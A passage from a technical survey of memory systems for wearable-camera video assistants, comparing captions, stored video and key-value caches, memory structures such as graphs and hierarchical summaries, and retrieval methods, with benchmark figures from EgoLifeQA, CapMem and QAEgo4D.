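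One question, set four days later in the recording, is what the wearer first ate with milk. The system chose the correct answer, pancake, when it used EgoGPT's captions, but chose banana when it used Gemini's.

Captions tend to omit small objects, even when everything they state is true. One question in Alam and colleagues' test depends on the exact wording of a board game card that fills a small part of the frame. The caption "I draw a card and read it" would be accurate but would not help answer that question. If the memory entry leaves out the card's text, a better search cannot recover it.

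Pronouns can be unclear even when people write the captions. Zhang and colleagues examined 92,131 facts that WorldMM, another memory system, had extracted from EgoLife's human-made captions and transcripts. About 10% contained an unresolved reference. In one, the wearer tells three housemates, "Come on, everyone mark it," but the entry doesn't say what "it" is. Neighboring captions often contain the missing noun, and some systems use them to clarify the entry before storing it.

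### Human captions and machine captions

For EgoLife, annotators watched the video at 0.8 times normal speed and talked continuously about what was happening. OpenAI's GPT-4o models merged their phrases and expanded them using frames and transcripts, and people checked the result. With these captions as the memory, accuracy on the 500 questions was 45.5%, compared with 36.0% for EgoGPT's captions. Accuracy with the annotators' original phrases was 31.5%, so the expansion and checking accounted for much of the advantage.

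The gap looks much smaller with 2026 models. Zhang and colleagues replaced EgoLife's human captions with machine-written ones and ran their system on all 2,905 EgoLifeQA questions, with a Qwen model as the reader.

| Measure | Human captions | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all questions | 61.5% | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Hit rate | 43.6% | 40.7% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy: objects | 62.7% | 61.4% | 56.0% |
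| Accuracy: past events | 59.5% | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Accuracy: habits | 58.8% | 59.8% | 59.1% |
| Accuracy: relationships | 63.6% | 60.5% | 59.9% |
| Accuracy: tasks | 67.1% | 70.1% | 68.2% |

The loss with Gemini 3 Flash is 1.2 points, or about 35 questions, and could be due to chance. With Gemma 4 31B, a model anyone can download, the loss is 4.4 points. The captions may not explain all of that loss, because Gemma also replaced GPT-5.4 in turning the captions into memory entries.

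Gemma's scores fell most on objects (6.7 points) and past events (5.7), and did not fall on habits and tasks. This is the pattern to expect if machine captions occasionally miss details. A missed detail matters less for a habit, which appears in dozens of captions, than for an object such as a set of keys, which may appear in only one or two.

The test replaced only the description of the pictures. The system still had EgoLife's corrected transcripts, which named the right speaker for each line, and the hand-written lists of who was wearing what. The 1.2-point drop therefore doesn't include the effects of misheard words, overlapping voices and automatic identification, all of which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge could lower accuracy further.

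Zhang and colleagues' main results rely on EgoLife's human captions, as do WorldMM's and the results for the rival systems they reran. These scores measure how well a system searches and reasons over a description that no ordinary wearer will have. Narrating a sixteen-hour day of video at 0.8 speed takes twenty hours, before any corrections. Alam and colleagues put the cost of captioning with Gemini 3 Flash at $0.84 per hour of video, or about $13 for the same day.

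Comparing systems that use the same captions is still informative, although the ranking could change if one design handles gaps and mistakes in the captions better. Zhang and colleagues' best score on EgoLifeQA, 63.8%, came from human captions with GPT-5.4 as the reader. They tested machine captions only with the Qwen reader, so it is unknown how far the 63.8% score would fall with machine captions.

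## Keeping text or keeping video

If a caption leaves out the keys on top of the fridge, the video might still show them. Deleting the video after captioning saves a lot of space, but it makes every omission and mistake in the captions permanent.

A system can keep only the captions, or it can keep the video, usually at low resolution. It can also keep the numbers a model computed from the frames, which avoids processing the frames again. A mixed design keeps captions for searching and some frames for checking details.

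### Keeping the model's own numbers

Visual features, which summarize what a frame shows, are the most compact form of stored numbers. Di and Xie's 2024 model kept 1.29 megabytes of them per minute of video.

A key-value cache is much larger. A VLM breaks each frame into tokens, and in every layer it computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. When a question arrives, the model compares the question's tokens with the stored keys and draws mainly on the values whose keys match best. The size of the cache is

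numbers stored = 2 × L × d × n

where L is the number of layers, d the length of each key or value, and n the number of tokens.

*Streaming Video Question-Answering with In-context Video KV-Cache Retrieval* (2025) introduced ReKV, which saves the model's key-value cache for the whole video stream. For each question, ReKV loads the relevant parts of the cache onto the graphics processor, and the model uses them to answer. ReKV can select these parts with a separate model that matches images to text, or with the answering model's own attention layers. *StreamKV* (2025) builds on the same idea but works segment by segment and compresses the cache.

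### Storage for a sixteen-hour day

Lando and colleagues kept only text, at 3.57 kilobytes a minute. Xiong and colleagues' system, MemLife, uses 0.68 megabytes an hour, or about 11 kilobytes a minute. Calì and colleagues report 66.07 kilobytes for a store that holds both the text and an embedding for each piece of caption. They warn that such figures are not directly equivalent, because the systems store different things.

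Each daily figure in the table is the per-minute rate times 960 minutes (16 hours), and each yearly figure is the daily figure times 365. The rows for Encode-Store-Retrieve and video are based on yearly estimates by Shen and colleagues, assuming these cover recording 24 hours a day.

| What the system keeps | Per minute | 16-hour day | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions alone | 3.57 KB | 3.4 MB | 1.25 GB |
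| MemLife's entries | 11 KB | 10.9 MB | 4.0 GB |
| Captions with embeddings | 66.07 KB | 63 MB | 23 GB |
| Encode-Store-Retrieve's text | 984 KB | 944 MB | 345 GB |
| Visual features | 1.29 MB | 1.2 GB | 452 GB |
| Low-bitrate 720p video | 10.9 MB | 10.5 GB | 3.8 TB |
| ReKV cache, 0.5-billion-parameter model | 68.92 MB | 66 GB | 24 TB |
| ReKV cache, 7-billion-parameter model | 329.64 MB | 316 GB | 116 TB |

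A phone with 256 gigabytes free could hold about 24 days of the video, or two centuries of the smallest captions. It could not hold one day of the larger ReKV cache, which takes up about 30 times as much space as the video. The cache saves computation but uses more storage. It also works only with the model that produced it, while captions can be read by any later model. Changing models would mean processing the whole archive again, which is possible only if the video was kept.

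Encode-Store-Retrieve's text takes up a surprising amount of space. Shen and colleagues estimate that it needs 0.517 terabytes a year, or 0.246 to 0.345 with compression, compared with 5.74 terabytes for video. The uncompressed text is only 11 times smaller than the video, whereas Lando and colleagues' captions are about 3,000 times smaller.

Most of the difference comes from describing four frames a second, or 240 a minute, whereas Lando and colleagues' smallest store holds two captions a minute. While the wearer works at a desk, nearly all 240 descriptions would be of the same screen. Shen and colleagues don't show their calculation, but 4,096 bytes for every frame, around the clock, matches their figure of 0.517 terabytes. If that is how they reached it, they assumed a size for each description rather than measuring it, and the assumption is generous, since 4,096 bytes hold roughly 700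 words. Near-identical descriptions should also compress by much more than half.

### The same score from far less data

On the multiple-choice version of QAEgo4D, Lando and colleagues' captions and the larger ReKV model both scored 56.0%, but the captions took up less than 1/90,000 of the space. These figures alone would give little reason to keep anything but text.

However, the two systems used very different models. Lando and colleagues reached 56.0% using Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to write the captions and DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, to read them. Accuracy was 51.9% when the captions came from LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the model behind the larger ReKV version, even though DeepSeek R1 still read them. With the same vision model, the cache therefore scored about four points higher than the text.

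The captioning prompt also included the Ego4D question templates on which QAEgo4D's questions are based, so the captioning model had information about the kinds of questions in the test. Without the templates, accuracy fell from 56.0% to 50.8% with Gemini's captions, and from 51.9% to 32.2% with LLaVA-OneVision's. A wearer's questions may not fit such templates, and a system that keeps the video can select the relevant details after a question is asked.

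Mistakes in the text can also carry over into later captions. Showing the captioning model its previous caption, which should have helped it follow events from one clip to the next, lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 51.6% with Gemini. Lando and colleagues suspect that the model repeated earlier errors to stay consistent with them.

### CapMem: captions against video

Liang and colleagues built CapMem to test directly whether a model answers better from its own captions or from the video. Its 75 egocentric videos total 33.7 hours and come from seven existing datasets, mostly Ego4D. They cover 16 kinds of activity, from repairing machinery to walking a pet, and none is longer than an hour.

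Twelve annotators wrote 2,109 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and two reviewers cut these to 1,276. Four models were then given the questions without the video, and the researchers set aside 352 that at least three answered correctly. They later restored 76 that did need the video, which brought the total to 1,000. Many of these questions depend on small visual details such as a color, a number or the position of an object.

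Each of 12 models answered under three conditions:

- In the blind condition, it saw only the question and the options.
- In the video condition, it received one frame per second, up to 768 frames (128 for the two InternVL models). For longer videos, the researchers spaced the frames evenly.
- In the caption condition, it first described every 30 or 60 seconds of video in at most six short sentences, then answered from the complete set of captions without seeing any frames.

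| Model | Video | 30-second captions | 60-second captions | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.8% | 55.7% | 53.2% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.3% | 52.0% | 51.4% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 45.0% | 49.3% | 46.9% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.3% | 42.8% | 43.7% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 39.6% | 41.8% | 39.6% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 37.2% | 37.2% | 34.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.8% | 47.7% | 44.9% | 26.1% |
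| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.2% | 39.6% | 39.0% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.1% | 42.3% | 40.3% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 35.4% | 36.3% | 35.2% | 27.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 42.8% | 42.1% | 39.8% | 28.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 39.4% | 35.8% | 34.3% | 29.3% |

Thirty-second captions beat video for eight of the 12 models. Gemini 3 Flash got the highest overall score using video, but because of budget limits it answered only 786 of the questions in that condition. Both InternVL models also did better with video, although they were given at most 128 frames. GPT-5.2 gained the most from captions, partly because its video score was so low, about the same as Qwen3-VL-4B's.

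The benefit of captions depended on video length. On videos longer than 20 minutes, which account for 792 of the questions, 30-second captions did better than video for ten models and 60-second captions did better for eight. On shorter videos, captions generally did worse.

The video condition was at a disadvantage on long videos because the frame limit left gaps, while the captions drew on every frame. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on six Qwen models, using the same frames in both conditions. The table gives the average lead of captions over video in percentage points, so negative numbers mean video did better.

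| Video length | Questions | 30 s, all frames | 60 s, all frames | 30 s, matched frames | 60 s, matched frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 minutes | 148 | −3.93 | −4.87 | −2.93 | −5.52 |
| 12 to 20 minutes | 60 | −2.52 | −4.72 | 0.00 | −4.72 |
| Over 20 minutes | 792 | +4.62 | +2.22 | +3.22 | +2.55 |

On long videos, captions kept a lead of 3.22 points with 30-second windows and 2.55 points with 60-second windows. To estimate the uncertainty, Liang and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of whole videos, since wrong answers tend to cluster within the same video. The 95% interval for the lead is 0.45 to 6.07 points with 30-second windows. With 60-second windows it is −0.11 to 5.23, so that lead could be due to chance.

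### Why captions can beat the video they describe

A caption can't contain more information about a scene than the frames it describes, so if a model answers better from captions, it must be making poor use of the frames. Liang and colleagues point to models' known weakness with material in the middle of a long input. Captions reduced that problem for some models, including GPT-5.2.

Their token counts suggest another cause. In the video condition, Qwen3.5-27B received 13.5 million tokens for about 726,000 frames, or fewer than 19 per frame, compared with roughly 200 per frame when it wrote captions. The test matched the number of frames, but in the video condition the model apparently saw each frame in much less detail, as little more than a thumbnail.

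The exceptions fit this explanation. The InternVL models received about 260 tokens per frame in both conditions, and Gemini 3 Flash about 1,100. All three did better with video. The video token count for GPT-5.2 is an estimate, so the cause of its large gain is unclear.

CapMem therefore shows that captions can beat the usual way of giving a long video to a Qwen model. It is weaker evidence that text can replace the recording because, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, they did not test systems that search the video first or work through it in pieces, which would be stronger competitors.

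Replacing Qwen3.5-2B with Qwen3.5-27B as the model that reads the same 30-second captions raised accuracy by 8.1 points on average. Changing the model that writes the captions made a difference of 2.2 to 6.1 points, depending on the reader and the caption length. An archive of old captions would thus become more useful as readers improve, but rewriting those captions with a better writer would require the video.

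### Spreading the cost over many questions

Captioning is expensive, but a system has to do it only once. If N questions use the same captions, the average cost per question is

C(N) = (T + t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N

where T is the number of tokens needed to write the captions and tᵢ the number needed to answer question i from them. For Qwen3.5-27B with 30-second captions, T works out at about 326,000 per video and each answer at about 8,000. One question therefore costs 334,000 tokens, while 32 questions cost 18,000 each.

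In Liang and colleagues' logs, answering from video used an average of only 13,500 tokens per question. At that rate, captions save tokens only after about 60 questions on the same video. Liang and colleagues' own comparison uses 743,000 tokens per question for video, which assumes 1,024 tokens per frame and would mean captions save tokens from the first question. Qwen3.5-27B answered all 1,000 questions from video in 33 minutes on one graphics processor. Writing and using both sets of captions took 96 minutes.

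The cost comparison favors captions when the model looks at the video in detail. For Gemini 3 Flash, captions become cheaper than video at the third question. In a separate run of 100 questions, answering from video cost at least $7.10, and both sets of captions together cost $5.88.

CapMem has about 30 questions for every hour of video. A wearer who asks five questions about a sixteen-hour day asks about one for every three hours, so the compute used for captioning is spread over far fewer questions. Captioning would still take less compute than processing the whole day's video in detail five times, but it would lose that advantage to any method that could find the right few minutes of video with less compute.

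### Captions to find the moment, frames to settle the detail

Liang and colleagues also combined the two in a method they call retrieve-and-verify. It starts with the answer that the model gave from the full set of captions. It then scores each caption against the question and its four options:

score = 0.65 × K + 0.20 × S + 0.15 × O + 0.35 × H

K measures keyword matches and gives rare words more weight. S measures similarity in spelling, O is the share of words in common, and H rewards matches with time expressions such as "before" or "last". The method selects up to three captions, at least 45 seconds apart, and adds the caption on either side of each. The model answers again from these captions alone.

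Next, the model receives four frames from each of the three stretches of video. It outputs which option the frames support and whether the support is strong, weak or absent. The original answer changes only if the support is strong and the question contains no clock time.

In the keys example, a caption for 8:40 might read "I move the fruit bowl and wipe the counter." The search could find it because one of the options contains the word "bowl", and a frame from a few seconds later could show the bowl on the fridge. With 30-second captions, the four frames cover up to 100 seconds, so they would probably miss the movement. If the caption read "I tidy the kitchen", the search might never find that stretch, and the frames would not help.

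In an example from Calì and colleagues, the captions placed a knife near the sink, and the reader answered "in the sink" when the correct answer was "in the strainer". The video frames might have shown where the knife was.

The largest gain was 5.3 points, for Qwen3.5-2B with 60-second captions. Qwen3.5-27B with 30-second captions rose from 49.3% to 49.4%. The 5.3-point gain may be overstated, because Liang and colleagues chose the rule for changing answers after studying errors on the same 1,000 questions. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

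Frames this far apart don't require a full recording. One still every 25 seconds comes to 2,304 stills in a sixteen-hour day. At 100 kilobytes each, they would take up about 230 megabytes, compared with 10.5 gigabytes for the video.

### Video access in MemLife

Xiong and colleagues tested MemLife with and without access to the recording. The version with access keeps low-resolution footage, redacted for privacy. Its reader searches the text as usual, but it can also request up to 50 frames and the transcript from any period.

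In the main results, video access raised accuracy from 56.5% to 57.8% on SuperMemory-VQA and from 52.8% to 53.2% on EgoLifeQA. It lowered accuracy from 52% to 50% on a test with 100 questions about recurring events. These results come from single runs in which the reader always output its most probable next word. Xiong and colleagues also ran the reader five times with some randomness in its word choices. On average, video access added 2.3 to 3.5 points in these runs on all four of their tests. This benefit is modest but fairly consistent, and not far below the best result for retrieve-and-verify.

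The remaining difference has several plausible causes. CapMem's captions are short and omit speech, so the frames can correct more, whereas MemLife's writer receives the transcript and can produce a paragraph of about 450 tokens for each half-minute. Many SuperMemory-VQA questions are about what people said or intended, which frames seldom show, while CapMem's questions were written to depend on visual detail. Low-resolution footage also can't answer questions about small print. Finally, checking the video is optional for MemLife's reader, so a mistake stated confidently in the text may go unchecked, whereas retrieve-and-verify uses frames for every question.

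Xiong and colleagues also tested how much room for improvement remains by comparing MemLife's text with oracle context taken from the source video, using a larger reader, Qwen3.6-27B. On SuperMemory-VQA, the reader scored 66.7% with the text and 68.2% with the video, a difference that could be due to chance. On EgoLifeQA, it scored 57.4% and 68.7%. Some of that 11-point gap comes from searches that missed the right moment, which keeping the video would not fix by itself.

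## How the memories are organised

What a search can find depends partly on how the system arranges its memory entries.

Suppose the wearer shares the house with Maya. At 30 seconds per caption, the hour from 8:00 to 9:00 produces 120 captions, including these six:

- 8:12: I put my keys in the fruit bowl on the counter.
- 8:15: I make tea in the blue mug.
- 8:27: Maya asks, "Is it today?" and I answer, "Yes, at four."
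- 8:40: I put the fruit bowl on top of the fridge and wipe the counter.
- 8:50: Maya brings an umbrella in from the hall.
- 8:52: Maya says, "Take it with you," and I put it in my bag.

### A flat list

The simplest store keeps all 120 captions in order, each with its time and embedding. Adding a caption doesn't change any of the others, and an error in one caption affects only the record of that half-minute. This kind of store works well for questions about one moment, such as what time the wearer came home.

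But a flat list has no links between moments. The 8:40 caption describes where the keys ended up but doesn't contain the word "keys", so a search for "keys" may return 8:12 and miss 8:40. Habits are also hard to judge. If the wearer asks what they usually drink in the morning, the search may return a dozen captions about tea without showing how many mornings began with coffee.

### Summaries by hour and day

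EgoRAG, the search component that Yang and colleagues built for EgoLife, uses a language model to supplement the captions with summaries of each hour and each day. To answer a question, EgoRAG uses the summaries to choose a day and then an hour, and gives the answering model the three most relevant 30-second clips.

The summary of the example hour might read "I come home, have tea with Maya and tidy the kitchen." That answers "What did I do this morning?" well, but it leaves out the keys. The summary prompt in *WorldMM* (Yeo, Kim and colleagues, 2025), adapted from EgoLife's, includes instructions to merge related events, remove trivial conversations and stay under a word limit. If another hour's summary mentions keys, EgoRAG may choose that hour and never reach the 8:12 caption. EgoRAG searches only once, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when that search misses.

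When the evidence for a question was more than a day old, EgoGPT answered 35.4% of questions correctly with EgoRAG and 25.0% without it. When the evidence was less than two hours old, EgoRAG made no real difference (27.2% with it, 28.2% without). The comparison favours EgoRAG because the model without it received only half an hour of video. On the older questions, that model could do little more than guess, which scores 25%.

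*Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues, 2024) had already used a deeper tree for household robots. The lowest level holds camera images and other sensor data. Above it are the objects in each scene, then events, then goals. A language model groups neighboring items and summarizes each group, repeating this until one summary covers the whole history.

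To answer a question, a language model starts with the top summary, opens branches that look relevant and closes those that don't help. If someone asks what colour the milk carton was, the model can go down to the picture and have a VLM examine it. It can also back out of a wrong branch, which EgoRAG cannot.

In simulation, the upper summaries raised accuracy from 4% to 32% on questions about histories of 100 household episodes. On 40 questions about real first-person video, accuracy was similar with and without them (28% and 25%, a difference of about one question), but they reduced the number of tokens used per question from 57,600 to 21,900.

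### Graphs of people, objects and events

A graph consists of nodes, which represent things, and edges, which represent the connections between them. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *EgoGraph*, have a language model read the captions and transcripts and extract four types of node: people, places, objects and events. In slightly simplified notation, each node and edge has the form

node = (type, name, attributes, times, descriptions)

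edge = (node 1, node 2, times, descriptions)

In the example hour, an edge dated 8:12 would connect the keys to the fruit bowl, and one dated 8:40 would connect the bowl to the fridge. A search that finds the keys can follow these edges, which the flat list lacks, to the fridge.

EgoGraph merges nodes whose text embeddings are similar, so "my mug" and "the blue mug" can become one object with a dated history. This partly provides the register of objects that captioning systems lack. But because merging depends on the wording, two different blue mugs could also be merged.

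*Agentic Very Long Video Understanding* (Rege, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes EGAgent, which stores its graph as rows in a database. Each row contains two entities and their types, a relation, a start and end time, and the text from which the model extracted the relation. A database query can list every recorded conversation with Maya this week, whereas a similarity search returns only a fixed number of close matches. EGAgent has four relations: "talks to", "interacts with", "mentions" and "uses". None of them expresses that the keys are *in* the bowl, so that detail would remain mainly in the attached text.

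M3-Agent also builds its graph around people and objects. According to Yeo and colleagues, it recognizes them from pictures while building the memory but makes little use of pictures when answering questions. *Advancing Multimodal Agent Reasoning with Long-Term Neuro-Symbolic Memory* (2026) describes M3-Agent's store as a combination of episodic and semantic memory that the agent searches only by embedding.

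A graph drops whatever doesn't fit its nodes and edges, and results from two systems suggest that adding text to the graph helps. EgoGraph scored 42.4% on EgoLifeQA using nodes and edges, and 45.8% when the model answering the questions also received the original text. *VL-MemKnG* (Lukina, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain on navigation videos, where adding text descriptions of video segments to a graph raised the share of questions with a correct top search result from 58% to 67%.

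Xiong and colleagues ran EGAgent with a 9-billion-parameter model and got 34.0% on EgoLifeQA. When MemLife's reader used EGAgent's captions without the graph, accuracy rose to 50.6%. The reader changed too, so the graph may not have caused the lower score, but good captions can clearly be effective without a graph.

### Several stores side by side

WorldMM keeps three memory stores. Its episodic memory holds captions and graphs at four time scales, from 30 seconds to an hour. Its semantic memory is a graph of lasting facts, such as who is friends with whom. Its visual memory holds embeddings of short video segments, along with the frames, which the system can look up by time. A language model chooses one store to search, examines the result, and searches again or stops, for at most five rounds.

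For the example hour, the episodic store would record that the bowl was moved, the semantic store might contain "I drink tea in the morning", and the visual store could show the keys in the bowl on the fridge. Using separate stores requires more preparation, and the model also has to choose between them and can pick the wrong one.

Most of WorldMM's accuracy comes from the episodic text. On 500 EgoLifeQA questions, the GPT-5 version scored 62.6% with episodic memory alone and 37.2% with visual memory alone. Using all three stores raised the score to 65.6%, which is 15 more correct answers than with episodic memory alone.

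Yeo and colleagues emphasize a larger gain on EgoR1-Bench, a set of 300 reasoning questions about the EgoLife recordings. Adding semantic memory to the other two stores raised accuracy on habit questions from 53.9% to 76.9%, or from 7 to 10 correct answers out of 13. On EgoLifeQA, the same addition produced three more correct answers out of 61 habit questions. Semantic memory may well help with habits, but six more correct answers across both benchmarks are not much evidence.

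### From events to general facts

A habit, such as usually drinking tea, isn't contained in any single moment, so a system has to derive it from events. In EgoGraph, a language model looks for patterns as new times are added to a connection in the graph. If Jack plays the piano on several days, the model can infer that he enjoys it. *EgoSelf* (2026) stores habits and preferences in a user profile beside its event graph, and *LightMem-Ego* (2026) uses a long-term semantic memory to identify routines.

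WorldMM processes the video in long segments. A language model converts each segment into triples, which are facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Its instructions are to extract relationships, preferences, habits and useful background knowledge, ignore one-off events, and list the events that support each fact. In the prompt's example, Alice doesn't eat cake at a restaurant and declines dessert at a friend's house, so the model should conclude that she prefers not to have dessert.

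The prompt allows the model to record a habit from a single event if the event clearly reflects one. If the wearer makes tea once a morning, each segment will contain at most one cup, so the model must either infer a habit from that cup or record no habit. In one published example, the wearer takes a pack of snacks to their room in the abridged summary, and one of the resulting facts is that the wearer "often eats" snacks. A count, such as tea on six of the last seven mornings, would be more useful, but WorldMM's triples don't include one.

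EgoCITE, the system built by Zhang and colleagues, looks for habits only when a question asks about them, instead of storing them in advance. When a question contains a word such as "usually", it gathers relevant events from different days and lets the reader look for the pattern. In their tests, its accuracy on habit questions was at least 5.8 percentage points higher than that of any earlier memory system they ran. This approach also avoids having to keep a list of habits up to date.

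### Revising old facts

WorldMM does have to keep its list up to date. When a new fact arrives, the system finds existing facts with similar embeddings and gives them to a language model, which decides what to remove and how to word the new fact. Yeo and colleagues write this as

new store = (old store − removed facts) ∪ updated facts

In Yeo and colleagues' worked example, the model reasonably combines "often eats fruits" with "often eats snacks". It also compares the old fact that Lucia likes sweet desserts with the new one that she dislikes overly sweet food, and the final list contains neither. They present this as removing a conflict, but it is a failure, because both facts could be true and they had prompted the model to return the new fact, revised if necessary.

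Some revision still seems better than none. Without it, a smaller version of WorldMM fell from 56.4% to 53.0% on EgoLifeQA, with the largest losses on questions about habits and relationships. The events remain in episodic memory, so the system may still be able to recover from a bad revision.

When an object moves, keeping the old fact and its date is safer than replacing it, because the wearer may ask where the keys are now or where they were at 8:30. EgoGraph updates an object's attributes to the latest values but also keeps dated descriptions. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) goes further, with a graph that records how each aspect of an entity changed and where each piece of information came from.

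### Entries that make sense on their own

Zhang and colleagues argue that no structure can restore context that the entries never contained. They found unresolved references in 10.1% of WorldMM's triples. They also checked 254,997 entries made with the extraction method of LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, and found that 17.4% contained speech copied word for word, such as Jake replying "Yes." These figures don't measure how many wrong answers such entries cause.

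In the example hour, the 8:52 caption contains "it" where a search would need "umbrella". A graph built from that caption could connect the wearer to "it", which would be no easier to find. But the 8:50 caption contains "umbrella", so a system can substitute that word for "it" before storing the 8:52 entry.

EgoCITE does this by giving a language model each caption along with those from the preceding five minutes, so the model can write "I put the umbrella in my bag." The 8:27 exchange is harder to repair, because five minutes of context won't help if Maya is asking about a plumber they last discussed the previous evening. Zhang and colleagues write that EgoCITE keeps the original wording in such cases, but the prompt they print has the model drop the entry.

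The system also sorts its entries into four groups, or views, which it can search separately:

| View | What an entry describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Handling an object, making a meaningful gesture or going to a named place | I put the umbrella in my bag. |
| Utterances | One thing that somebody said, with its content spelled out | Maya tells me to take the umbrella with me. |
| Activities | One goal, usually pursued for several minutes | I tidy the kitchen after having tea. |
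| Conversations | One topic and the people discussing it | Maya and I discuss what I need for the evening. |

Actions and utterances come from individual captions, while activities and conversations come from half-hour windows. The model splits entries that combine separate events, so the 8:40 caption becomes one entry about the bowl and another about wiping the counter. A single embedding for both events would match neither very well. After a search, EgoCITE retrieves the original captions from the times it found, so the reader doesn't have to rely on the rewritten entries.

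All four views describe what people do and say. The model is prompted not to create an entry if the wearer merely sees the keys on top of the fridge at noon. The rewriting also doesn't connect the keys to the bowl's move, because the two captions are 28 minutes apart. A graph or a second search for the bowl could make that connection. Zhang and colleagues used a plain vector database to isolate the effect of better entries, and they expect that richer structures could still help.

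### What each part of EgoCITE adds

Zhang and colleagues started with plain captions and added one part at a time, testing each version on EgoR1-Bench:

| Version | Accuracy | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain captions | 61.3% | 40.7% |
| + four views | 69.7% | 54.3% |
| + rewriting with context | 71.3% | 59.3% |
| + time-aware search | 75.3% | 62.7% |

On 300 questions, the four views added 25 correct answers, rewriting added 5, and time-aware search, which accounts for words such as "last" and "yesterday", added 12. These results only partly support the argument about missing context. Rewriting directly addresses missing context, but it added the fewest correct answers, and a gain of five could be chance. The four views, which added the most, are a way of organizing the memory.

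Rewriting raised the hit rate by five points, so it probably helped the search. The increase might have been larger if Zhang and colleagues had added rewriting before the views, but they report results only for adding it afterwards. The gain from time-aware search may be slightly inflated, because they chose one of its settings using 100 questions from the same benchmark.

In a separate test, the full system scored 73.3% using only the broader entries (activities and conversations), within two points of its score with all four views. It scored 69.7% using only actions and utterances.

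### Longer histories

As a history grows, so does the number of entries that resemble the right one. Bärmann and colleagues measured this by joining simulated household episodes of about six minutes each:

| Episodes in the history | 5 | 15 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 57% | 50% | 46% | 45% | 31% |

The tree kept token use nearly constant, at roughly 9,000 to 11,000 per question, even for a long history, but the answers became less accurate. The simulator supplied the correct objects and actions, so mistakes in recognizing them cannot explain the decline.

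The declines over the EgoLife week were smaller. EgoGraph's accuracy was 51% on first-day questions and 45.8% on all questions from the seven days. EgoCITE's accuracy fell 4.8 points over the same period, compared with 11.9 for a GPT-5.4 agent that worked from the full text. These are running averages that include the first day's questions, so accuracy on the later days alone must have fallen further. Some of the decline may be because later questions were harder.

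The longest simulated history spans nearly two months but contains only about ten hours of activity. The EgoLife recordings cover one week. Both are far shorter than the years of recording a personal memory would eventually have to handle.

### Deletion and forgetting

Systems that forget mostly do so by compressing. EgoGraph summarizes the descriptions of an entity once it has more than 100 timestamps, a number that a kitchen or a housemate could reach quickly. A summary for the fruit bowl might keep "usually on the counter" and lose "on top of the fridge at 8:40". *StreamMeCo* (2026) compresses M3-Agent's memory graph to make it more efficient. In robotics, the survey *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) lists a 2026 paper on learning to choose what to forget in a robot's episodic memory.

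The papers on EgoGraph, WorldMM and EgoCITE report no tests of deleting memories on request. Suppose Maya asks the wearer to erase the 8:50 clip. A system with a flat list can remove the clip's caption and embedding, but one with hourly and daily summaries would also have to rewrite every summary that drew on the clip. EgoCITE has already copied the word "umbrella" from the 8:50 caption into an entry dated 8:52, so deleting only the 8:50 entry would leave the word in memory.

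General facts are even harder to trace. WorldMM's model lists the supporting events when it first extracts a fact, but the prompt for merging facts doesn't include those lists. After a merge, the system may no longer be able to determine which of the original facts came from the deleted clip.

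## Finding the right moment

At one entry every 30 seconds, a sixteen-hour day adds 1,920 entries to the memory, and the reader may receive only a dozen of them. When the wearer asks where the keys are, those dozen need to include the entry for 8:40, when the bowl went on top of the fridge.

Most text-memory systems start with similarity search, which compares the question's embedding with the one stored for each entry. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

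sim(q, m) = (q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + … + q_d m_d) / (|q| × |m|)

where q and m are the embeddings of the question and the entry, d is how many numbers each contains, and |q| and |m| are their lengths as vectors. Embeddings that point in the same direction score 1. With only two numbers each, a question at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against an entry at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 against one at (1, 0). The system returns the K entries with the highest scores.

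A high score means that two texts are about similar things, not that one answers the other. The entry "Maya asks me where my keys are" would score very well for the keys question but doesn't contain the answer.

### Whole captions or pieces

Splitting a caption that covers several events gives more precise matches, but a piece may be hard to interpret on its own. Calì and colleagues compared the options on the multiple-choice version of QAEgo4D, using the same captions throughout and retrieving up to 12 units per question.

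| Search method | Accuracy | Hit rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match pieces, pass on whole captions | 56.4% | 79.0% | 70.7% |
| Match and pass on whole captions | 55.6% | 80.4% | 72.3% |
| Match and pass on pieces | 54.2% | 76.6% | 67.5% |
| First method, reranked | 53.8% | 79.0% | 70.7% |
| Third method, reranked | 53.4% | 82.4% | 74.3% |
| First method, with keyword search added | 53.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% |
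| First method, with a time cut-off | 52.8% | 68.0% | 58.8% |

The winning method finds the 36 best pieces, looks up the captions they came from, removes duplicates and keeps up to 12 captions. For the keys question, the piece "I put the fruit bowl on top of the fridge" could match, and the reader would also receive the rest of that caption.

The keyword version ranks every piece twice, once by embedding and once by shared words, and scores each piece by adding 1/(60 + rank) from the two rankings. Reranking uses a second model to reorder the first results by relevance to the question.

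The reranked form of the winning method used the same captions in a different order but scored 2.6 points lower. Either the order affects the reader's answers or differences of this size are partly noise. The scores are consistent with a test of 500 questions, which would put the first method four questions ahead of the second. Passing on whole captions is a sensible choice, but these results don't show that matching pieces first works better than matching the captions directly.

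### When more captions lower accuracy

Calì and colleagues then increased the number of captions, which raised the hit rate from 53.4% to 98.2% and recall from 42.7% to 97.9%. Accuracy peaked at 12 captions and then fell, even though the reader was almost certain to have the evidence.

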